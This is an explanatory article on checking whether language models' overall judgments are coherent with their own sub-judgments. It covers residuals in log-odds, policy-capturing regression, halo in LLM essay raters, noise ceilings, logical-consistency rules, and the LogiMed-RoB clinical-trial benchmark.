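# Checking whether language models' overall judgments follow from their own stated sub-judgments

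## What it means for a verdict to follow from its parts

A large language model can judge a case as a whole or piece by piece. For example, it can read the report of a clinical trial and rate how misleading the result might be overall, or rate the randomisation, the missing data and the measurement of outcomes separately. It can judge the quality of an essay or the probability of an event in the same two ways. People who read such ratings tend to assume that the overall answer is based on the smaller ones. In 2026 several researchers tested that assumption.

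One small example comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who gave seven models the records of 300 batteries. Each battery came from an older or a newer production line, and technicians had charged each one either slowly or fast. Potash asked how likely a battery picked at random from the 300 would be to keep more than 80% of its capacity if technicians charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered 0.6735. In separate conversations, where no answer could influence another, the same model gave the share of batteries from each line (0.54 older, 0.46 newer) and the chance that a slowly charged battery from each line kept its capacity (about 0.79 and 0.39). Those smaller answers settle the larger one:

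0.54 × 0.79 + 0.46 × 0.39 ≈ 0.605

This is also the correct answer. The 0.6735 is 132 out of 196, the proportion of slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. But the technicians had used slow charging mostly on the older line, where it worked better, so that proportion overstates how well slow charging works overall. The model got every piece right but gave a total that was inconsistent with them. Only two of the seventy answers to questions of this type (ten per model) differed noticeably from what the model's own pieces implied.

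The *verdict* is the model's overall answer, 0.6735 in the example. The *components* are its narrower judgments on the same case, here the two shares and the two chances. The *composition rule* is the function that computes a verdict from the components, here an average of the two chances weighted by the two shares. Applying the rule to the model's own components gives the *implied verdict*, 0.605. The *residual* is the difference between the verdict and the implied verdict.

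For probabilities, researchers usually measure the residual in log-odds, because percentage points understate disagreements near the ends of the scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 (three to one). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a probability of one half has log-odds of zero. Moving from 1% to 2% doubles a risk, and in log-odds it counts about as much as moving from 33% to 50%. The verdict of 0.6735 has log-odds of 0.72 and the implied verdict has log-odds of 0.43, so the residual is +0.30 after rounding. Near the middle of the scale, a residual of 0.1 is roughly 2.5 percentage points.

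Probability theory dictates the rule for the batteries. In other cases somebody has to choose a rule, and the choice can determine whether there is a mismatch. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, had models grade clinical trials with a tool from Cochrane, an organisation that produces reviews of medical evidence. The tool divides the risk of bias into five domains, each rated "low", "some concerns" or "high". On one trial Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, rated four domains "some concerns" and one "low", then rated the trial as a whole "high". Huang and colleagues apply a worst-of rule, under which the overall rating equals the most severe domain rating, and they call the result a severe violation. That seems too strong, because Cochrane's handbook chapter, *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024), also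 allows "high" when concerns in several domains together substantially lower confidence in the result. Four domains out of five might well qualify. The rating was wrong according to the experts, who had said "some concerns", but whether it followed from the domain ratings depends on which version of the rule is applied.

### Accuracy, calibration, coherence and faithfulness

Whether a verdict follows from its components is a separate question from whether it is true. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) treats accuracy, calibration and coherence as different questions about a model's answers, and faithfulness is a fourth. An invented case shows how a model can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose a shipping forecast puts the chance of a storm at 40%, and shipments in fact arrive late 80% of the time in a storm and 20% of the time otherwise. The correct probability of a late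 arrival is then 44%. Four imaginary models answer as follows, and each gives a new verdict after the forecast drops to 10%, which lowers the correct probability to 26%.

| Model | Storm | Late if storm | Late if no storm | Implied verdict | Verdict | Verdict after forecast drops to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 80% | 20% | 44% | 44% | 26% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 20% | 68% | 68% | 32% |
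| C | 80% | 80% | 20% | 68% | 44% | 26% |
| D | 40% | 80% | 20% | 44% | 44% | 44% |

*Accuracy* is agreement with the truth. A label is accurate if it is the right one, and a probability is more accurate the closer it is to the correct probability, if that is known. On the original forecast, the verdicts of A, C and D are accurate and B's is not.

*Coherence* is agreement among a model's own answers under a stated rule, whether or not the answers are true. Model B is coherent but wrong, because it doubles every storm forecast and its verdict follows from the doubled forecasts. Model C reaches the right verdict, but that verdict doesn't follow from its other answers, and the residual is −0.99. Real models often produce answers like C's. Cochrane's tool has a published algorithm that turns answers to factual questions about a trial into a rating for each domain. Huang and colleagues found that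 in 635 of 2,769 domain ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the experts' rating when asked directly, but applying the algorithm to its own answers to the factual questions gave a different rating.

*Calibration* cannot appear in the table because it is a property of many answers taken together. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. A model can be well calibrated and still give little information. If 44% of all shipments arrive late, a model that answers 44% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which shipments are more likely to be late. Joy found that accuracy and calibration moved in opposite directions in Laya, a small model that sorts requests into categories and assigns probabilities to them. When Joy rebuilt Laya's probabilities for 60 narrow categories from its answers about 18 broad ones on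 one dataset, accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.046 to 0.124.

A stated reason or component is *faithful* if it played the part in producing the verdict that the model's answer presents it as playing. Models A and D give identical answers on the original forecast, so those answers alone can't distinguish them. When the forecast changes, A's verdict moves and D's does not, which shows that the storm did not produce D's 44%. Researchers distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with this distinction, with the view that faithfulness comes in degrees, and with the argument that assessing it requires counterfactual tests, such as changing the forecast for A and D. Even these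 tests are indirect, because nobody can observe the decision itself, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a test of this sort on six models and 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. This figure probably understates how much the concepts mattered, since an answer that two findings each support will survive the loss of either one. Still, it is low enough to show that a correct answer with sensible reasons is weak evidence that the answer depended on those reasons.

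### What the check offers where nobody knows the answer

Measuring accuracy requires an answer key. For many of the questions that people most want to put to a model, there isn't one: the event lies in the future, or the quality of the essay is itself the matter in dispute. Coherence needs only the model's answers and a rule. When the rule is a law of probability, incoherence also carries information about truth. The verdict and the implied verdict are two estimates of one quantity, and if they differ, at least one of them is wrong. The size of the residual is the least by which they can be wrong between them, a bound that follows from simple arithmetic:

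|residual| ≤ error of the verdict + error of the implied verdict

The 0.30 residual in the battery example came entirely from error in the verdict, while model C's 0.99 in the table came entirely from error in the components. The residual alone doesn't show where the error lies, and a residual of zero doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as model B shows. In practice, though, large residuals do indicate bad answers. Potash built puzzles with known solutions and found that verdicts with residuals above 0.5 had two to five times the average error of verdicts with residuals of at most 0.1, depending on the model. However, the two most coherent models produced only six of these large residuals between them.

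The laws of probability apply to anyone who states probabilities. By de Finetti's theorem, a bettor who breaks them can face bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a rubric, such as a rule that an essay's grade is 60% argument and 40% style, applies only to those who have adopted it. If a model's overall grade departs from the rubric, that may be unfair to a student who relied on it, but it doesn't by itself make the grade false.

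The other reason to care is that a breakdown gives people like that student something to understand and, if need be, to dispute. Suppose a model rates a trial "high" for risk of bias and cites missing outcome data, and the trial's investigators then produce the data. The correction should affect the verdict if the verdict rests on its components, but it may make no difference if the verdict came from somewhere else. Cochrane's procedure for human reviewers guards against this. Reviewers may override the rating that the algorithm proposes, but Higgins and colleagues require them to justify doing so. An unexplained residual is like an override with no reason given. Strictly, an appeal needs faithfulness, which is harder to establish than coherence. But when a verdict already disagrees with the stated components, there is little reason to expect that correcting one of them will fix it.

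### Judgment analysis and policy capturing

Psychologists have asked a similar question about human experts since the 1950s. They started from the *lens model*, which Egon Brunswik developed from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as symmetrical. The criterion, on one side, is what a person wants to know but cannot observe, such as tomorrow's weather. The person's judgment is on the other side. The cues that the person can observe, such as today's temperature, sit between the two like a lens. A cue's influence on the judgment may differ from its real relation to the criterion. The person's accuracy, called achievement, is the correlation between judgment and criterion.

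Kenneth Hammond applied the model from perception research to clinical judgment. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes a study in which ten clinicians estimated the IQ of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. For each clinician, the researchers fitted an equation that predicted that clinician's estimates from four features of the responses. This way of recovering a judge's habits from a series of decisions is called *judgment analysis* or *policy capturing*.

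The equation came from *regression*, which finds the weighted sum of some inputs that best reproduces a set of outputs. Suppose a teacher grades many essays overall and also scores each for argument and style. A regression might return

overall = 1 + 0.6 × argument + 0.3 × style

An essay with 7 for argument and 5 for style then has a predicted grade of 6.7. If the teacher gave it 8, the error is 1.3. The method picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Each weight can be read as the expected change in the overall rating when that input rises by one unit and the others stay fixed, an interpretation that *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* defends. The usual measure of fit is *R²*, the share of the variation in the outputs that the equation reproduces. It is 1 if the equation predicts every grade exactly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average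 each time. For yes-or-no decisions, the weighted sum predicts the log-odds of a yes, and the procedure is called logistic regression.

Hammond's equations, fitted on 39 patients and tested on the other 39, predicted the clinicians' estimates with a median correlation of 0.85, which squares to about 0.72. By 1964 Hammond and his co-authors were describing the clinicians' inferences as nearly identical with multiple regression. Hammond later admitted that he had overemphasised the technique, since the lens model doesn't require people to combine cues that way. A formula can reproduce a judge's estimates without resembling how the judge makes them. Asking the judge doesn't reliably settle the question either, because people's reports of their own weights only partly match the weights recovered from their judgments, as *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) notes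 in its review of that research.

Policy capturing works on language models with little change. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) described 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights using 45 yes-or-no features, such as delay or access to counsel. They fitted one logistic regression to the court's decisions and another to each model's, then compared the weights. They wanted to detect models that reach the court's decisions for different reasons.

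In that study, as in Hammond's, the inputs to the regression are external cues, meaning one record of the case's features that is used for every judge. (One of the ten models tested, GPT-5.4-mini, also coded the features of the court cases, but the equations for the court and all ten models used the same coding.) To test whether a verdict follows from its parts, the inputs have to be the judge's own answers about the parts. With external cues, a model that misreads the evidence of delay can end up with the same low weight as a model that reads it correctly but thinks delay unimportant. Using the model's own answers removes that ambiguity, because they already include any misreading, so the weights describe only how the model gets from its view of the parts to its view of the whole.

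When a model rates the components itself, they are no longer independent of the model. A delay in a court case is on record before the model reads the file, but a general impression of the case may shape both the model's rating of that delay and its verdict. The ratings can therefore fit the verdict well even if the model did not base the verdict on them.

A stated component may also be a poor report of what the model has registered. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) divides the judge's side of the lens into two steps, in which the model encodes a text in its internal states and then reads those states out into an answer. Asked whether German texts came from a person or an AI, the models often ranked them the wrong way round, although a simple classifier applied to their internal states could tell the texts apart. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's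 underlying estimate from many different responses. For the best models, a single stated probability carried over 90% of the inferred estimate's predictive power, but for weak models it carried much less. Stated components are therefore likely to be better evidence in strong models than in weak ones, though on some tasks, such as judging authorship, they may mislead even when the relevant information is present in the model.

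## Designing the test: the rule, the questions and the noise

Before collecting answers, a researcher has to choose a composition rule and decide how to ask the questions and how often to repeat them. A poor choice can make a sound judgment look inconsistent with the model's sub-judgments, or hide a real inconsistency.

### Where the rule comes from

Some rules come from logic or probability theory. One is the law of total probability, which gave the implied verdict for the batteries. Another is that two things can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. A model that breaks such a rule has given at least one wrong answer, whatever its reasons.

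But these laws often hold only under certain conditions. Multiplying the probabilities of two claims gives the probability that both are true only if the claims are independent. The rule for the batteries holds only if nothing besides the production line affected both the choice of charging method and the capacity. Potash stated that assumption in the prompt. Without it, a model could have allowed for some other influence and given a different total without contradicting itself. Even when two claims may not be independent, probability theory limits the probability that both are true. If the claims have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability of both must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. A verdict of 0.5 satisfies that rule, but most guesses would too, so passing is only weak evidence of consistency.

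The rule can also come from a published procedure, such as Cochrane's for clinical trials. A mismatch then shows that the model departed from the procedure, which counts against it only if someone told it to follow the procedure and the procedure allows no exception. Procedures written for people usually leave some discretion, so a faithful version of the rule may permit more than one verdict. For example, Higgins and colleagues allow two overall ratings for a trial with three domains at "some concerns" and none at "high". The worst-of rule that Huang and colleagues use for scoring permits only "some concerns". Their formal definition of a structural violation is closer to Cochrane's text, because it covers only overall ratings milder than the worst domain, and Cochrane's text treats the worst domain as a minimum.

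People often agree on the general form of a rule but not on its numbers. Most teachers would accept that a better argument should never lower an essay's grade, even if they disagree about how much the grade should rise. A rule is *increasing* if this holds for every component, and a researcher can test whether a model's judgments fit such a rule by comparing pairs of cases. Suppose a model gives one essay 7 for argument, 6 for style and 6 overall, and gives another 6 for argument, 6 for style and 7 overall. No increasing rule could produce both overall grades, because the first essay scored higher on argument and the same on style but got the lower grade.

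An *additive* rule is stricter. Each component contributes its own amount regardless of the others, so if raising the argument score from 5 to 7 adds a point to a badly written essay, it must also add a point to a well-written one. Failing this test is much less serious, because a judge may reasonably think that a good argument is worth little if nobody can follow the prose. Cochrane's worst-domain rule isn't additive either.

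If nobody knows the rule, the researcher has to estimate it from the verdicts, as Hammond did for the clinicians. There is then no outside standard to judge the model against, so a large residual only marks a case where the model departed from its usual practice. A poor overall fit could mean that the verdicts don't rest on the components, that the equation has the wrong shape, or that a component is missing. A good fit needs checking on new cases, because a flexible equation can match almost any verdicts it was fitted to.

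Whatever the rule, a test can detect that a model isn't following it only in cases where ignoring the rule would change the overall judgment. If slowly charged batteries from both lines had done equally well, the shares of the two lines would not have affected the implied verdict, and a model that couldn't combine the shares with the success rates would still have passed. Potash therefore kept only puzzles in which the conditional probabilities differed by at least 0.10 to 0.15, and in which the correct probabilities of the event and of the hidden facts lay between 0.1 and 0.9. Trials rated "low" in all five domains are similarly uninformative for testing a worst-domain rule.

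### Considerations that nobody asked about

A verdict may rightly depend on something that isn't on the list of components. For example, a teacher who scores essays for argument and style might fail a well-argued, well-written one for plagiarism. The residual would be very large even though the verdict was correct.

In probability problems, the researcher can rule this out by specifying all the possibilities. Some of Potash's puzzles describe a broken pump and state that it has exactly one of three faults. The researcher can check whether the model has accepted this by seeing whether its probabilities for the three faults add up to 1. Cochrane requires reviewers to rate all five domains and forbids them to add any, on the grounds that the five cover every type of bias currently understood to affect randomised trials. If a model rated all five domains "low" but rated the trial "high" because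 of who had paid for it, it would break the procedure even if its suspicion was reasonable.

For most other verdicts, such as the quality of an essay or the risk of a business plan, nobody can be sure that the list of components is complete. Researchers can add a component for "anything else that matters", but the model may simply repeat its verdict there, which guarantees a good fit even if the verdict doesn't follow from the other components. They can also instruct the model to use only the listed components. This makes a mismatch easier to interpret, but the test then measures whether the model obeys the instruction, and the model may reach its ordinary verdicts differently.

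A better approach is to compare the residuals with recorded but unlisted features of the cases. If longer essays get higher grades than their component scores imply, length is influencing the verdict in a way the components miss. The comparison can't settle whether length should matter, but it does link the mismatch to a specific feature.

### Asking together or separately

Asking for the verdict and the components in one prompt takes the least compute. The model reads the case once, so its answers are likely to be based on the same interpretation. But the model can also adjust one answer to match another.

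Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measured how much difference this makes, using 20 character sketches. In one, Tomasz hikes every weekend with a field guide and keeps a notebook of the birds he has seen. Models estimated the probability that he drives a long-haul truck, that he belongs to a birdwatching club, that both are true, and that at least one is. Jhang asked for these estimates in four separate calls and also in a single call, then subtracted the probability of the less likely statement (here, the truck) from the probability of both. The result should never be positive. On average, it was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher with separate calls for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the last tested at two levels of reasoning effort. All four differences were below five points, which Jhang had set in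 advance as the smallest difference that would matter.

Jhang points out that the experiment can't establish whether showing a model the statements side by side makes it apply the rule. A joint prompt makes the constraint visible, but it also puts related numbers into one reply, while separate calls let each answer vary on its own. The figures are also averages, not counts of violations. For Sonnet 5.5, and for Flash at high effort, the average was already below zero with separate calls, so the joint prompt may have moved many answers that were already within the limit.

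The order of the questions matters within a single conversation. If the components come first, the model can see them when it gives the verdict. Agreement then shows that the model can apply a rule to numbers it can see, which is useful to know if people will use the model that way. But it is only weak evidence of the verdict the model would have given without them. If the verdict comes first, the model may choose components that justify it.

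One experiment suggests that an earlier score in the prompt can shift a model's judgment. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included a note that the text was a revision, with a score for an earlier attempt. The researchers had drawn that score at random from the range below 4, the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note, by between 0.03 and 0.71 points. The researchers tried remedies on only one model and task, where neither a warning to disregard the note nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. On a company's classification data, a note with a wrong earlier label changed about 10% of correct judgments to that label.

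This is indirect evidence about verdicts and components, because an earlier score for the same text isn't a component and the note contained more than a number. In the few cases that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined closely, the note's presence mattered more than the particular score in it. Still, it would be rash to treat a score as an independent judgment when the model has just seen another one.

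Separate sessions, which Potash used for the batteries, avoid the problem because each question goes into a new conversation along with the whole case. Cochrane similarly asks human reviewers to answer each factual question about a trial independently, except where one answer determines which questions come next. But in separate sessions the model may read the question differently each time. If "risk" meant the chance of harm in one session and the severity of harm in another, the residual would measure the ambiguity of the word. Precise questions help prevent this. To get the probability of an event given that a news source was careful, Potash asked the model to suppose that it had learned this "from a completely reliable check", so that doubt about the source could not affect the answer.

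Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran language models on nine human-rated datasets, both with the whole rubric in a single request and with a separate request for each criterion. Their main conclusions were the same either way. However, they were asking whether cheaper classifiers could replace the language models, and the choice of format could still change how well a verdict matches its components.

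Separate sessions are the better default for testing coherence, but also running some cases with a joint prompt is worth the little extra effort. If a mismatch disappears when the model's answers appear together, the model was able to reconcile them but didn't do so across separate sessions. If the mismatch remains, ambiguity between sessions is less likely to be the cause.

### Halo and the essay-rater audit

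Asking separately also reduces *halo*, the correlation among component ratings that comes from a general impression of the case rather than its actual qualities. If a model's scores for argument and style both mostly reflect its general impression of the essay, either score will predict the overall grade, and no regression can establish which of them influenced it.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) audited 12 language models with methods psychologists use on human raters. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, and amended them once before computing any main results. The main material was 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, whose rubric awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. Each model scored each essay three times, giving all five competency scores in one reply. Eleven of the models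 also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a 2012 automated essay scoring competition. The twelfth model's provider had withdrawn it partway through the study.

Competency scores would correlate even without halo, because people who write well tend to do several things well. To allow for this, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the competency. *Residual halo* is the average correlation between competencies in the part of the scores that those predictions leave unexplained. ("Residual" here means a departure from the statistical prediction, not from an implied verdict.) It averaged .264 across the 12 language models, ranging from .15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

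Whether the models show more residual halo than human raters depends on the essays. Two of the ASAP sets include scores for separate traits from two trained raters. The raters' residual halo was between .00 and .07 on set 7 and .26 on set 8. The models' mean exceeded the pooled human figure of .148 by .116, just over the margin of .10 that Sunkavalli had chosen in advance.

That comparison set models scoring Portuguese competencies against people scoring English traits. Sunkavalli therefore had the models score the same traits on the same English essays, and analysed models and people together. The result reversed:

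| Essay set | Human raters, analysed alone | Human raters, analysed with models | Models, median | Models, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | .00–.07 | .36 and .47 | .19 | .07–.36 |
| ASAP set 8 | .26 | .53 and .59 | .37 | .27–.58 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people on either set. Sunkavalli treats this as the better estimate but considers the question unresolved, partly because the check came after the first result was known. The same people's scores gave a halo of at most .26 in one analysis and at least .36 in the other, so a halo figure from one study can't serve as a benchmark for another unless the essays, the traits and the statistical analysis all match.

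Sunkavalli also tested the remedy by having six of the cheaper models score 125 ENEM essays again, with a separate call for each competency. Halo fell in five of the six models, and the median fell from .31 to .16. This test wasn't in the original plan, but the effect is large. Some remaining halo was to be expected, since every call contained the whole essay and the model could still form a general impression of it.

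Another part of the audit comes close to a direct test of coherence. Eleven models gave 125 ENEM essays a single score out of 1,000 under a holistic rubric, instead of the five competency scores that normally add up to the total. The change moved a model's average score by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores in one direction and 0.41 in the other. If the overall score should equal the sum of its parts, those are large average residuals. They don't prove the models incoherent, because models may consider qualities outside the five competencies when they use a holistic rubric, and they may use one long scale differently from five short ones.

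### Repetition and the noise ceiling

A model may give a different answer when asked the same question again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured each model's agreement across its runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 when the models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, and 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 when they chose the better of two conversations. Even the steadiest model gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversation pairs. All three models were erratic when judging a summary's fluency, though two were fairly steady when judging its coherence.

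Setting the *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero doesn't always remove the variation between repeats. In Sunkavalli's data, the temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of that variation, depending on the model, so for some models much of it would remain. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also found variation in seven models at temperature zero. Scores from two identical runs matched exactly between 64% and 98% of the time, depending on the model and the material. A single run at temperature zero, such as Huang and colleagues used, can't show how much noise is left.

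Kim and colleagues also show that, without that information, two models can look equally sensitive to a change when one is much more sensitive. They reversed the scoring scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, and converted the answers back. On one set of summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score under both scales 81% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 82% of the time. But when nothing changed, Gemma repeated its own scores 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86%. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by 17 percentage points for Gemma and only 4 for GPT-5.4. A study of coherence needs the same kind of baseline, because the mismatch between a verdict and its components may be no larger than the mismatch between two attempts at the verdict.

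When a researcher uses regression, the baseline takes the form of a *noise ceiling*, the largest share of verdict variance that any rule could explain:

noise ceiling = 1 − (variance between repeats of the same question ÷ total variance of the verdicts)

In Sunkavalli's data, a typical model's repeated total scores for the same ENEM essay had a variance of 1,877, or a standard deviation of about 43 points out of 1,000. The variance of a model's scores across all essays and repeats was about 20,100. The ceiling on R² is therefore about 0.91 for single scores and about 0.97 for averages of three. A rule with an R² of 0.80 would explain 88% of the variance in single scores that any rule could explain. If the ceiling were 0.82, the same R² would explain almost all of it.

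The ceiling applies only if the components come from different replies than the verdict. Within one reply, the same random variation can shift both the verdict and the components, so a rule can appear to explain noise. The ENEM totals are an extreme case. Each total is the sum of the five scores in the same reply, so a simple sum fits it perfectly. Noise in the components, however, lowers the fit of even a correct rule.

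### Measuring the persistent residual

For individual residuals, the aim is to separate mismatches that recur from mismatches that come and go. Potash asked some questions in three wordings ("What is the probability that...", "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...") and calculated the residual for each wording. The *persistent residual* is the typical size of what is left after removing the variation between wordings:

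persistent residual = √(mean squared average residual − noise variance ÷ number of wordings)

The variance for each of the two items is the sum of squared deviations from that item's average, divided by one less than the number of wordings.

| | Residuals in three wordings | Average | Average squared | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Item 2 | −0.6, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
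| Mean of the two | | | 0.245 | 0.175 |

The noise variance is 0.175, and the persistent residual is √(0.245 − 0.175 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.43. The subtraction is needed because averaging three noisy numbers leaves some noise, which becomes positive when squared. Without it, a perfectly coherent but erratic model would seem to have a persistent residual. If the amount subtracted is larger than the first term, the estimate is zero.

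If someone asked each question only once and happened to get 0.5 for the first item and −0.6 for the second, the two items would look similar. Averaging over wordings removes the second item's mismatch but not the first's.

Potash further divides the persistent residual into a lean that all items share and a spread between items. In the example, the lean is 0.35 (the mean of 0.7 and 0) and the spread is about 0.25, and their squares add up to the square of 0.43. A researcher could correct a shared lean by subtracting a constant from every verdict, but no constant will correct errors that differ from item to item.

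Two items can illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few for a real estimate. Potash had 83 sets of three residuals for each model, and the 95% intervals were still between 0.11 and 0.33 wide, so an estimate of zero may only mean that the study was too small. "Persistent" also means only that the incoherence persisted across the wordings tested. Potash's three wordings are close paraphrases, and a misunderstanding common to all of them would count as incoherence. Since Potash used each wording once, the noise variance combines the effect of the wording with ordinary variation between runs. Separating the two would require repeating each wording.

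### What to fix before collecting data

- **The rule.** Write it as a function that gives a verdict, or a set of permitted verdicts, for every combination of components. Put any assumption it needs into the prompt.
- **The components.** Decide whether the verdict may use anything else, and record other features of the cases that might explain a residual.
- **The cases.** Include enough on which a plausible wrong rule would give a different verdict from the right one.
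- **The layout.** Specify which questions share a conversation, and in what order.
- **The model version.** Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered Sunkavalli's average ENEM score by 133 points. If verdicts came from one version and components from the other, that change would look like a residual. Collect both over the same days, in mixed order.
- **The repeats.** Set the number of wordings and the number of runs of each.
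- **Awkward answers.** Probabilities of 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds. Potash replaced anything beyond 0.01 or 0.99 with those values, and between 6.6% and 9.6% of each model's answers lay at or beyond them. Missing answers and replies containing several numbers need a policy too.
- **What counts as failure.** Sunkavalli chose a margin for excess halo but no rule for passing. The average model cleared the margin, while only five of the 12 did so individually, and the plan didn't say which of these mattered.

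## Checking categorical verdicts against a fixed rule

Many verdicts are categories, such as "yes" or "high risk", so researchers have no log-odds from which to compute a residual. Instead, they use a fixed rule to check whether each verdict fits the model's other answers, and count the violations. A wrong rule or a long list of checks can make a model look far less consistent than it is.

### Logical consistency between statements

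Logic supplies the simplest rules. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" to each of several statements.

| Rule | What breaks it | Random answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Negation: exactly one of P and not-P is true | Accepting both or rejecting both | 50% |
| Implication: if P is true, Q is true | Accepting P and rejecting Q | 75% |
| Conjunction: "P and Q" is true exactly when both parts are | Accepting "P and Q" but not both parts, or both parts but not "P and Q" | 50% |

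Pass rates for different rules are not comparable, because a model that guessed would seem more consistent on implications than on negations. A model that always answered "no" would pass every implication and conjunction but fail every negation. For implications, counting only the cases in which the model accepted P is fairer, because only those cases can violate the rule.

With open-ended questions, someone also has to decide what counts as the same answer. If a model answers "Mercury" when asked which planet is closest to the Sun, and "the planet Mercury" when asked which planet is not, it has contradicted itself, but a program that looks for identical text would miss it. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to detect such repeats, and people agreed with its decisions 98% of the time. The human annotators unanimously found a repeat in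 95 of the 240 decisions used to compare them with each other, though that set may not be representative.

Early systems used logical rules to check and repair a model's answers. *BeliefBank* (2021) added a memory of past answers to a model without changing the model. An earlier draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), describes two ways to improve the stored answers. The first is to run a constraint solver, a program that looks for the answers that best satisfy a list of weighted rules. If a model accepts that a swallow is a bird but denies that it is an animal, the solver can flip one of these answers. The second is to ask the model again with other relevant answers in the prompt.

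ConCoRD, the system in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), uses a second model to predict whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, then chooses the candidate answers that fit together best. It improved performance in several settings without further training. The chosen answers are poor evidence of the original model's consistency, because a separate program selected them for consistency. The second model can also misclassify how two sentences are related, and ConCoRD then enforces a rule that doesn't hold.

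Tests from 2026 still find many violations, especially with negation. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 families of logic problems, each a set of reformulations of one problem. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the families and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on 60.3%. On nested negations, such as "it is not true that the door is not locked", GPT-5.4 was consistent on only 50%. Explicit reasoning improved its results on nested negation but introduced new failures on quantifiers (words like "all" and "some"), leaving its total at 86.6%. The problems came from templates, so results in ordinary prose could differ.

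The wording of a negation can also affect accuracy, even when the meaning stays the same. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy depending on whether a prompt used a prefix or the word "not", a contrast like "impossible" versus "not possible". Larger models were often less consistent on implication and transitivity in all three model families tested in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), though the paper cautions that this doesn't make them worse reasoners overall.

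### LogiMed-RoB

Grading a clinical trial involves a longer chain of rules. Huang and colleagues built their benchmark, LogiMed-RoB, from 626 expert assessments of results from 201 trials. For each one, a model answers 22 factual questions, which Cochrane calls *signalling questions*, such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting. Some questions apply only after certain answers to earlier ones. The model also rates the five domains and the trial as a whole, and the benchmark has a measure for each step:

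- *Atomic consistency* is the share of conditional questions that the model handles correctly, answering "not applicable" exactly when its earlier answers rule the question out. It doesn't measure whether the answers are true.
- *Domain consistency* is the share of domain ratings that match what the decision algorithm gives for the model's own answers.
- *Aggregation consistency* is the share of overall ratings that match the worst of the model's own domain ratings.

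An assessment is consistent end to end only if it passes every check. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the ten models tested. It returned usable output for 554 assessments, with these results:

| Step | Checks per assessment | Single checks passed | Assessments passing all checks | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 10 | 98.88% | 88.99% | 89.4% |
| Domain | 5 | 87.61% | 46.75% | 47.2% |
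| Aggregation | 1 | 99.64% | 99.64% | 99.6% |
| End to end | 16 | | 45.13% | 42.1% |

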